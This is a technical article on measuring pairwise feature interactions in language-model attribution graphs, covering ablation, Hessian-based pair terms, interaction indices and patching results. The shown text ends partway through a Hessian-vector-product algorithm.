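# Measuring pairwise feature interactions in attribution graphs with thousands of active features

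## Feature-level attribution graphs and the cost of pairs

An attribution graph shows how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions inside the model that respond to something recognisable, such as the name of a US state or the end of a clause. Each arrow has a number for how much one feature contributed to a later feature or to the predicted word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks from their internal workings, have used these graphs since 2025 to study how models recall facts, add numbers and find rhymes.

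A reader can see where a node's activity came from by adding up the arrows that lead into it. But an effect that two features have only in combination gets no arrow of its own. Finding these effects requires examining features in pairs, and a graph with a few thousand features contains millions of pairs.

### Features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position. Most MLP neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

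Sparse dictionaries are the usual way round this. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that re-expresses one of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few learned directions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which presents an open-source library for building attribution graphs, give the general form:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

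The vector $h$ comes from the model, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $f$ is one such as ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often by a factor of 32 or more, and training pushes most of its entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. An active feature is one whose activation is nonzero at a given token position of the prompt, so a feature that is active at two positions counts twice.

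A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary trained to reconstruct the vector it reads. A transcoder instead reads an MLP's input and is trained to approximate the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. Per-layer transcoders use one dictionary for each MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which introduced the present form of attribution graph, used cross-layer transcoders. Its largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

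Researchers still dispute how real these features are. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies account for around half or more of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next, so an interaction between two of these less stable features may have no counterpart in a second dictionary trained on the same model. Pairwise interactions can also be measured between neurons whose weak activations are set to zero, using the same arithmetic.

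### Building the graph

The first step is to swap every MLP for its transcoder, which gives a replacement model. With the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of test prompts. To explain a particular output, they therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt. They add an error term to each transcoder's output, equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the denominators rescale the model's vectors.

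After these changes the local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is the function $f$ inside each feature. Between one feature's activation and the next feature's preactivation (its value before $f$ applies) everything is linear, so the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has a simple definition:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

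Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's preactivation with respect to $a_s$. Token embeddings and error terms also have outgoing edges, and the edges into a feature sum exactly to its preactivation. One backward pass from a target, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives all its incoming edges. The software repeats this for the likely next tokens and for each active feature, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of active features. A pruning step then discards nodes with little influence on the output, typically nine in ten of all nodes.

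In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the attribution graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Dallas activates features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word Austin. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Hanna and colleagues tested the middle step on the same model. When they suppressed the Texas features and amplified features for California, the most likely next word changed from Austin to Sacramento.

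A graph with frozen attention patterns doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Explaining that requires pairs of features, because attention depends on products of features at two positions. Ameisen and colleagues foresaw that this would cause a "quadratic explosion". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

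### Ablation and gradients

The Texas experiment is an intervention. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero, running the model again and recording how the output changes. In practice, the experimenter computes the change in the transcoder's output, $W_{dec}(z' - z)$, where $z$ is the original feature vector and $z'$ is the same vector with the chosen entry set to zero, and adds it to the output of the original MLP. The resulting change in the model's output measures the feature's total effect through every path, whereas an edge in the graph measures a direct effect along paths that touch no other feature. Ablating $n$ features one at a time takes $n$ forward passes.

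Gradients take less compute, because a single backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every feature activation. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's activation estimates how much the output would drop if that feature were set to zero. This method, called first-order attribution, treats each feature's effect as linear and independent of the other features.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built the earlier form of these graphs this way in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and layer-to-layer vectors of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and studied how it matches verbs to subjects. For each feature, they estimated the effect of replacing its activation on "The teacher" with its activation on "The teachers", then kept the features and edges above a threshold. Fewer than 100 nodes explained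 most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. The simple gradient estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two activations instead. A straight-line estimate can be expected to fail this way, since its error grows with the square of the change (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026).

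The evidence for the newer graphs is also fairly good for single features. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another, summed over all paths in the graph, with the effect of ablating the upstream feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. None of these checks shows what happens when two features are ablated at once.

### Why separate effects mislead

Suppose the output is the product of two features that both equal 1, so the output is also 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, and so does removing both. The separate losses therefore sum to 2, but the joint loss is only 1. Gradients overcount in the same way. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so first-order attribution credits each feature with 1, for a total of twice the output.

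The discrepancy is the interaction. For features $i$ and $j$ and an output $F$, with all other features left as they are,

$$I_{ij} = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{without } i) - F(\text{without } j) + F(\text{without both})$$

For the product this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A positive interaction means that the two features do more together than their separate contributions add up to, where a separate contribution is what a feature adds when the other is absent. In the product, each feature alone adds nothing and the two together add 1. It is easy to get the sign backwards by thinking in losses, because the same interaction equals the two separate losses minus the joint loss, and there the separate figures are the larger ones. Three small functions show the cases, again with both features equal to 1:

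| Output | Both present | Without first | Without second | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row shows redundancy. Either feature suffices on its own, so ablating them one at a time has no effect, and an investigator who ran only those ablations would conclude that neither matters.

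A similar case occurs in DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA sequences. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports ablations of two rows, which are individual components of one of the model's feed-forward layers. Ablating one raised the model's loss by 0.0218, ablating the other raised it by 0.0064, and ablating both raised it by about 2.04. The paper gives the interaction as +2.01, computed on the loss. On a score where higher is better, such as the loss with its sign reversed, the interaction would be −2.01, so any reported interaction needs its output stated with it. These rows are not dictionary features, and the pair is a striking case rather than a typical one, but it shows that small separate effects can be a poor guide to the joint effect.

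Attribution graphs also contain conjunctions, hidden in the function $f$. For example, a feature might stay at zero until its preactivation exceeds 1 and then equal its preactivation. If two sources each contribute 0.6, their edges correctly sum to the feature's activation of 1.2, but removing either source lowers the preactivation to 0.6 and switches the feature off. The two edges therefore don't show the interaction between the sources, which is 1.2, the feature's entire activation.

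Ameisen and colleagues found features that look like conjunctions in Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation of 36 + 59. One set responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Reversing the sign of the final-digit features on either number suppressed this set and the rest of the final-digit pathway. A conjunction would produce this pattern, but reversing a feature is a stronger intervention than removing it, and measuring an interaction in the strict sense also requires a run with both sources removed.

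Dictionaries absorb some conjunctions into single features. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". A dictionary that only adds features cannot distinguish the compound from "star" and "coffee" occurring together, so it needs a separate feature for the compound. How much interaction remains between features therefore depends partly on the dictionary. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) shows that some does remain, since pair terms improved predictions about unseen feature combinations in all 18 settings tested. These terms cannot simply be read from the finished graph, because the freezing that makes its edges linear also removes any useful second derivatives.

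### The number of pairs

A set of $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features after an initial pruning by influence. The upper figure partly reflects their settings, because they capped the graph generator at 5,000 feature nodes. By comparison, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) keeps the 4,096 most influential features, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps 7,500, and Shabalin and Piotrowski allowed up to 100,000 on prompts of 8 to 20 tokens.

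| Active features | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 600 | 179,700 |
| 4,096 | 8,386,560 |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 |
| 7,500 | 28,121,250 |
| 100,000 | 4,999,950,000 |

The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Lindsey and colleagues advise training transcoders to have five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should contain, and pruning afterwards. There are then 25 to 100 times as many pairs before pruning as after.

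Measuring pairwise interactions requires passes through the model, storage, and human reading. Reducing one of these requirements may not reduce the others.

Measuring the interaction between two features takes four outputs: one with nothing ablated, two with one feature ablated, and one with both ablated. The unablated output can be reused for every pair, and each single-ablation output for every pair that includes that feature, but each pair needs its own joint ablation. With 5,000 features, that means 12,497,500 joint ablations per prompt. At an assumed 100 forward passes a second, the single ablations would take 50 seconds and the joint ones nearly 35 hours.

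Storing the effect of every pair on a single output takes only 50 megabytes, for 12.5 million numbers at four bytes each. But an attribution graph also explains the activation of every feature in it, and recording the effect of every pair on every other feature would take up to 62 billion numbers, or about 250 gigabytes. Memory is already a problem for graphs without pair terms. Hanna and colleagues warn that the table of edges becomes prohibitively large on long prompts, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the number of features for the same reason.

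Human attention is scarcer than either. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced reader needs about two hours to work through one graph, and Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it took a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. Language models now do part of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had one sort features into groups with a shared meaning, and on 100 prompts about capital cities it recovered the intermediate step in 97. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that automates the full interpretation of a graph. These tools were built for graphs of single features and the edges between them. Interpreting a pair term also requires explaining why two features should matter jointly. For the Dallas prompt, a human annotator reduced the graph to 21 features in five groups, but 21 features still form 210 pairs.

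## What counts as an interaction, and in which function

An interaction is a property of a function, so the same two features can interact strongly in one function and not at all in another. An investigator first has to choose the function by deciding what stays fixed while the features change. The investigator also has to choose a measure, since several common ones give different numbers for the same pair. The choice of function matters more, because on a standard attribution graph it can make every pairwise interaction term zero.

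### Why the frozen graph has no second derivatives

The output is a function $F$ of the feature activations. With attention and normalisation frozen, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which returns zero up to a threshold and its input unchanged above it. Both JumpReLU and ReLU are linear on each side of the threshold, so $F$ is piecewise linear. The Hessian of $F$, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the activations, is therefore zero except at a threshold.

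Some methods for building attribution graphs freeze the thresholds too. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version that fixes each ReLU in its on or off state on the prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* blocks gradients through the feature activations so that each edge measures only a direct effect. A function with frozen thresholds is linear throughout, so even joint ablation gives an interaction of zero. When the thresholds aren't frozen, joint ablation can give a large interaction even where the Hessian is zero.

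A small case shows this. Let two features $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, and let

$$F(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$$

The output is 0.5. Removing either feature gives ReLU(−0.5), which is 0, and removing both also gives 0. The interaction is therefore 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5, which is the entire output. Near the intact prompt, though, $F$ is $a + b - 1.5$, and its second derivative is 0. A change in $a$ alters the effect of $b$ only if it is large enough to cross the line $a + b = 1.5$.

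Thresholds also limit which interactions one feature can express. Because a preactivation is a sum of contributions, a feature that is active on the inputs $x+y$ and $z+w$ must also be active on $x+w$ or $z+y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from two digits, since a feature that responded to 1+4 and 2+3 would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. With plain ReLU, two sources that push a feature in the same direction can only have a positive interaction or none. JumpReLU also allows a negative one. For example, if the threshold is 1, the preactivation is 0.5 without either source, and each source contributes 0.6, then the activation is 1.7 with both sources, 1.1 with only one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is −0.5.

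### Recovering the missing terms

One remedy is to unfreeze attention and normalisation. The score that determines how much one position attends to another is a product of a query vector and a key vector. If feature $i$ writes direction $d_i$ at the query position and feature $j$ writes $d_j$ at the key position, their joint contribution to the score is $a_i a_j\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. With normalisation fixed, the second derivative of this expression is constant, so the Hessian gives the interaction in the score exactly. Later steps add further curvature. The transcoder thresholds also remain, so the Hessian would still not capture the interaction in the ReLU example.

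A more thorough remedy is to differentiate the original model with respect to the feature activations. Changing a feature's activation from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ adds $(a_i' - a_i)\,d_i$ to the output of the original MLP, and everything downstream runs as usual, so the transcoder thresholds drop out of the function. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the downstream map is smooth for the usual parts of modern language models, including softmax attention, the GELU and SiLU activations, and both common kinds of normalisation. Models whose own MLPs use ReLU still have the original problem. The pair terms also no longer split up over downstream features, because the intermediate computation now runs through the original MLPs. For effects on a predicted token, this still seems the best default, since ablation experiments can change the same activations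 and so test the estimate directly.

Smoothing the thresholds keeps the graph's own features. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, replace ReLU with SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They do this after training and change nothing else. On the example above, the result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Interaction in the smoothed function | Its second derivative times both activations |
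|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

With heavy smoothing, the derivative is accurate for the smoothed function, but that function approximates the real one poorly. Light smoothing gives a good approximation, but the derivative vanishes again. The derivative never exceeds about 0.45 for any value of $\beta$, while the true interaction is 0.5.

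Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object that SoftPlus smooths every internal neuron separately, which weights the surroundings of a prompt unevenly. They smooth the network's output instead, by averaging it over Gaussian noise $\delta$ added to the input. Averaging the Hessians at the noisy points would give zero, since nearly all of them are zero, so they use an identity that needs only gradients:

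$$\nabla^2 \bar F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Sigma^{-1}\delta\,\nabla F(x+\delta)^\top\right]$$

Here $\bar F$ is the smoothed output and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. On a toy network whose second derivative should average 2.5 around the test point, this estimate stayed near 2.5 for all but the smallest noise levels, while SoftPlus reached 2.5 only within a narrow band of $\beta$. The amount of noise still matters, since on the ReLU example the smoothed derivative peaks at 0.48 and falls off on either side. The proof also assumes a function with a bounded slope, so it does not cover JumpReLU, which has a jump. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses another smooth stand-in for ReLU because it gave less noisy explanations, which suggests that the choice is still made by trial and error.

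The four-output formula uses finite differences instead of derivatives. It is exact at any threshold but requires one joint ablation per pair. Deep Feature Interaction Maps, an older method that Janizek and colleagues describe, is a compromise that takes less compute. It measures how much one feature's attribution changes when another feature changes. In the example, the gradient with respect to $b$ falls from 1 to 0 when $a$ is removed, so the method detects the interaction but measures it as 1 instead of 0.5.

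For the direct effect of two sources on one target feature, the graph already holds everything needed. If the target has preactivation $h$ and incoming edges $A_i$ and $A_j$, the interaction in its activation is

$$f(h) - f(h - A_i) - f(h - A_j) + f(h - A_i - A_j)$$

This takes no forward pass at all. It is valid only while attention and every other feature stay fixed.

### Holding downstream features fixed or recomputing them

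Suppose the output is $a + b + 2c$, where $c$ is a downstream feature equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$, and $a$ and $b$ are again 1. If the experimenter holds $c$ at its original value of 0.5, the four outputs are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the interaction is 0. If the model recomputes $c$ after each ablation, the outputs are 3, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 1, all of which passes through $c$.

Recomputation can also produce interactions when every step is linear. Suppose feature $i$ drives feature $j$, $j$ alone sets the output, and every value equals 1. Removing $i$ also eliminates $j$, so the output is 0 whether we remove $i$, $j$, or both. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although the two features only form a chain. If we instead hold $j$ fixed while removing $i$, the interaction is 0. It is also easy to subtract $j$'s original contribution by accident after removing $i$ has already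 eliminated it. The output with both removed is then −1, and the interaction is again 0. The dials defined above work this way, so a Hessian taken with respect to them will not match an ablation that sets the recomputed activation of $j$ to zero.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) addresses the same issue for an attention head followed by an MLP. It defines a gap between the effect of ablating both, recomputed jointly, and an estimate of that effect from frozen activations. It then gives a first-order formula for this gap, with a remainder that grows at most as the square of the perturbation. A linear chain would produce the first-order part.

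Ameisen and colleagues use two intervention procedures, which differ in whether features inside the patched layers can respond. In constrained patching, they compute the altered MLP outputs once and clamp them over a range of layers, so features inside the range cannot respond. In iterative patching, they recompute those features step by step, which captures downstream effects but lets errors accumulate through repeated encoding and decoding. They use constrained patching to validate graphs. They also avoid adding a cross-layer feature's output at every layer of a live run, because a change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next, and the effect would be counted twice. A joint ablation under constrained patching omits any interaction that passes through features inside the clamped range. Reports of an interaction should therefore include the layer range and whether attention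 could change.

### Measures of a pair

The cheapest measure is the pair term, the Hessian entry multiplied by both activations:

$$P_{ij} = a_i a_j \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a_i\, \partial a_j}$$

It approximates the interaction at the intact prompt, $I_{ij}$, which compares the four outputs with all other features present. To see why, expand each ablated output around the intact one, writing subscripts for derivatives:

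$$F(\text{without } i) \approx F - a_i F_i + \tfrac12 a_i^2 F_{ii}$$

$$F(\text{without both}) \approx F - a_i F_i - a_j F_j + \tfrac12 a_i^2 F_{ii} + \tfrac12 a_j^2 F_{jj} + a_i a_j F_{ij}$$

In the four-output formula, the first-order terms and the self terms (those containing $F_{ii}$ and $F_{jj}$) cancel, leaving $a_i a_j F_{ij}$ plus terms of third order and above. For a smooth function, $I_{ij}$ exactly equals $a_i a_j$ times the average of $F_{ij}$ over the rectangle between "both present" and "both absent". The pair term uses the value at one corner instead of that average. In the ReLU example, the corner value is 0 but the average is 0.5, which comes entirely from the line where the threshold lies.

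Integrated Hessians, the measure that Janizek and colleagues propose, samples second derivatives along a path. It builds on integrated gradients, which average a feature's gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the real one. Applying that operation twice gives the contribution of feature $j$ to the contribution of feature $i$. With a baseline of zero, for two different features,

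$$\Gamma_{ij} = a_i a_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 uv\, F_{ij}(uv\,a)\, du\, dv$$

where $a$ is the vector of all activations. All the $\Gamma$ values, including the self terms $\Gamma_{ii}$, add up to the output minus its value at the baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the same construction as one attribution operator applied to another, and notes that summing over one index recovers the ordinary attributions. Janizek and colleagues illustrate its use with a network that computes exclusive-or, where the output is high if exactly one feature is on. The trained network is flat around every data point, so the Hessian is zero there, but the path crosses the curved region and the method returns a negative interaction.

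A second family of measures keeps the four-output formula and changes the company the two features keep. For a set $T$ of other features that remain present,

$$\delta_{ij}F(T) = \big[F(T \cup \{i,j\}) - F(T \cup \{j\})\big] - \big[F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T)\big]$$

The first bracket is what $i$ adds when $j$ is present, and the second is what $i$ adds when $j$ is absent.

If $T$ contains every other feature, this is the interaction at the intact prompt. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) sets out, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices from game theory are weighted averages of this quantity over all possible sets $T$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, choose weights that make the single effects and pair values add up to the total output change. Their procedure adds the features in random order, evaluates $\delta_{ij}$ on those that come before both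 $i$ and $j$, and averages over orders. For $n$ features this gives

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \frac{\delta_{ij}F(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

The older Shapley interaction index lacks this additivity, and Dhamdhere and colleagues show that it can exaggerate interactions or give them the wrong sign. Their own index includes interactions among three or more features in the pair values, so a large value need not come from the pair alone. On average, only a third of the other features are present when their index evaluates a pair. With 5,000 features, the intact prompt gets a weight of about 8 in 100 million, and most of the weight goes to runs with so many features ablated that a language model may no longer be doing the task. The exact sum is also infeasible to compute with this many features, so investigators have to estimate such averages by ablating random subsets.

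The measures disagree even on small functions, here with all features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero:

| Measure, for features $a$ and $b$ | $ab$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$ | $abc$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair term | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, $\Gamma_{ab}+\Gamma_{ba}$ | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Interaction at the intact prompt | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Integrated Hessians assigns half of the product $ab$ to self terms, although neither feature has any effect alone. For $abc$, the three pairwise Shapley-Taylor values sum to the output, but the three pairwise interactions at the intact prompt sum to three times the output, so their total can't be treated as a share of it. With that caveat, the interaction at the intact prompt is the most suitable target for an attribution graph, because the graph explains one run of the model and this interaction is measured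 in that run, with everything else in place.

### What replaces an absent feature

So far an absent feature has had an activation of 0. Zero is a natural baseline for a dictionary feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but setting thousands of features to zero at once produces a state that no prompt would. The alternatives are the feature's mean activation over some set of prompts, or its activation on a counterfactual prompt that differs in a chosen respect. For a product of two features with baselines $b_i$ and $b_j$, the interaction is $(a_i - b_i)(a_j - b_j)$. If both activations are 1, baselines of 0 give an interaction of 1, and baselines of 0.5 give 0.25. If the baselines come from a counterfactual prompt that leaves either feature at 1, the interaction is 0.

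A counterfactual restricts the measurement to what differs between two prompts. Replacing Dallas with a city in California should leave the features for "capital" almost unchanged, so their interactions would drop out of the measurement even if the answer depends on them. The counterfactual helps explain why the model output Austin rather than Sacramento, but not what it needed to name a capital.

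MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, average over a distribution of replacements. If the replacements for the two features are drawn independently, their formula is the four-output formula with averages in place of the ablated outputs. If the replacements are correlated, the formula also subtracts the amount the correlation alone would produce. For a product, the result is $(x-\mu_X)(y-\mu_Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, where $\mu$ denotes a mean. In a plain-language companion post, they also suggest a quick check for interactions in any set of components, which is to ablate them all at once and compare the effect with the sum of the separate effects. A mismatch proves that interactions exist but doesn't show which components interact, and a match may only mean that the interactions cancel.

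*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023), an early comparison of these methods on language tasks, showed how much the baseline matters. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so they knew which input symbols had to interact. Their score is 1 if a method always ranks the true partner highest, and about 0.5 for random rankings. One language consisted of correctly nested brackets of two types, and one baseline swapped each bracket for the other type. Jumelet and Zuidema then scored a larger model, RoBERTa, on English sentences, counting words as partners if a grammatical parser links them.

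| Method | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, swapped type | English, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating the pair | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.746 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.741 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.577 |

The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.413 on brackets but 0.93 on a simpler language in which the first two symbols had to match. A zero baseline was poor on brackets but among the best on English, so performance on brackets did not predict performance on English. Integrated Hessians did worse here than in tests by Janizek and colleagues, where it was the quickest to identify the strongest interactions in simulated data. All of these experiments used input symbols rather than dictionary features, and the English scores rely on the assumption that a model's interactions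 follow grammar.

### Interactions inside ordinary patching results

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that interactions affect even experiments on one component at a time. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt but gives one component, such as an attention head, the activation it has on a corrupted prompt. Write $Y_{11}$ for the clean output, $Y_{01}$ for the output with only the component corrupted, $Y_{10}$ for the output with only the component clean, and $Y_{00}$ for the fully corrupted output. The usual patching effect is $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues split it in two:

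$$Y_{11} - Y_{01} = \underbrace{(Y_{10} - Y_{00})}_{\text{pure effect}} + \underbrace{(Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction here is between the component and everything that bypasses it, namely the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. It has the same form and the same sign as $I_{ij}$. The authors also express it through an averaged Hessian:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

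The vectors $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass between the two prompts, and $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the downstream map averaged over the parallelogram that the four runs span. This is the rectangle average from above, with vectors in place of single activations. The interaction is at most the length of $\delta_M$ times the length of $\delta_B$ times the greatest curvature in that region, so similar prompts give small interactions. A downstream map that only adds the two changes gives none. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, and most of these are additive in this way. In 99 of 129 such programs from a popular benchmark, every interaction was below 0.00001, which makes these benchmarks a poor place to test methods for finding interactions.

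In trained models, the full patching effect and the pure effect often rank components differently. Across the attention heads of GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.603 on a gender bias task and 0.513 on a task about comparing years, but 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. In larger models, the correlation on the year task fell as low as 0.10.

The most detailed results concern sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". An earlier manual study had found a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Induction heads help detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from that name. Negative name movers push towards the wrong answer. The rank correlation was 0.919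 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced them with three different ones. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the second design on 1,000 prompt pairs and measured effects on the difference between the two names' scores (logits).

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
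| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by pure effect but twelfth by patching effect, because other heads make up for much of its loss. The induction head contributes almost nothing unless the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt. Either ranking can therefore be misleading on its own. Both effects are averages, and the pure effect varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation exceeded the absolute value of its mean.

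If several components are patched together, interactions also arise among them. The multi-component theorem in the paper states that the joint loss equals the sum of the separate patching effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. For 26 heads, that is about 67 million terms. The published cross-interaction of a pair is the joint loss minus the two separate losses, which is $-I_{ij}$, so every pair value needs its sign reversed to match the definition used here:

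| Components | Published value | Interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition L8H6 and induction L5H5 | −0.503 | +0.503 |
| S-inhibition L8H6 and negative name mover L10H7 | +0.630 | −0.630 |
| Backup head L10H2 and the three name movers | +0.260 | −0.260 |
| Backup head L10H10 and the three name movers | −0.015 | +0.015 |
| The 26 circuit heads and the other 118 | −2.52 | +2.52 |

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that detects the repeated name have a positive interaction. Part of this may be the chain effect described earlier, because these heads work in sequence and the model recomputes downstream activations. A sign alone does not identify a mechanism, since the pairs of S-inhibition heads with negative name movers also involve a dependency but have a negative interaction. Their sign is negative because the effect that depends on the S-inhibition head is harmful.

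The two backup heads show why interactions need to be measured pair by pair. L10H10 has a clearly negative interaction with the rest of the model, which looks like redundancy with the name movers, but its interaction with the name movers is close to zero. L10H2 has only a small interaction with the rest of the model (−0.07), but its patching effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. In the last row of the table, ablating the circuit lowers the score difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 other heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

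Vaidvanathan and colleagues also varied the baseline for four early MLPs in the year task. With mean activations as the replacement, ablating MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, an interaction of −0.216. With activations from a single corrupted prompt, the interaction was −0.194. The interactions for all six pairs of these MLPs kept their sign when the baseline changed, though one shrank by about a third and another grew by nearly half.

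## Computing pair terms with Hessian-vector products

A prompt with 5,000 active features has about 12.5 million pairs, but 5,000 Hessian-vector products give the pair terms for all of them on one output. A Hessian-vector product is the Hessian multiplied by one chosen vector, computed without building the matrix. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, derived the exact procedure for networks in training, where the variables are the weights and the Hessian is too large to store. When the variables are feature activations, the matrix is small enough to store, so an investigator can compute every entry.

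### The algorithm

The function is the default suggested above, the original model's output with adjustable feature contributions. Each active feature $i$ gets a scaling variable $s_i$, which starts at 1. If the feature has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the software adds $(s_i - 1)\,a_i d_i$ to the output of the original MLP at that feature's layer and position. This leaves the MLP output unchanged at $s_i = 1$ and removes the feature's contribution at $s_i = 0$.

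1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activation and decoder direction of every active feature. Treat these as constants from here on.
2. Run the model again with the scaling variables attached, all at 1, so that the software records how the output $F$ depends on them.
3. Take the gradient $g$ of $F$ with respect to $s$, and keep the computation graph of the gradient itself. Entry $g_i$ equals $a_i\,\partial F/\partial a_i$, the first-order attribution of feature $i$.
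4. Choose a vector $v$ with one entry per feature and compute the dot product $g \cdot v$, which is a single number.
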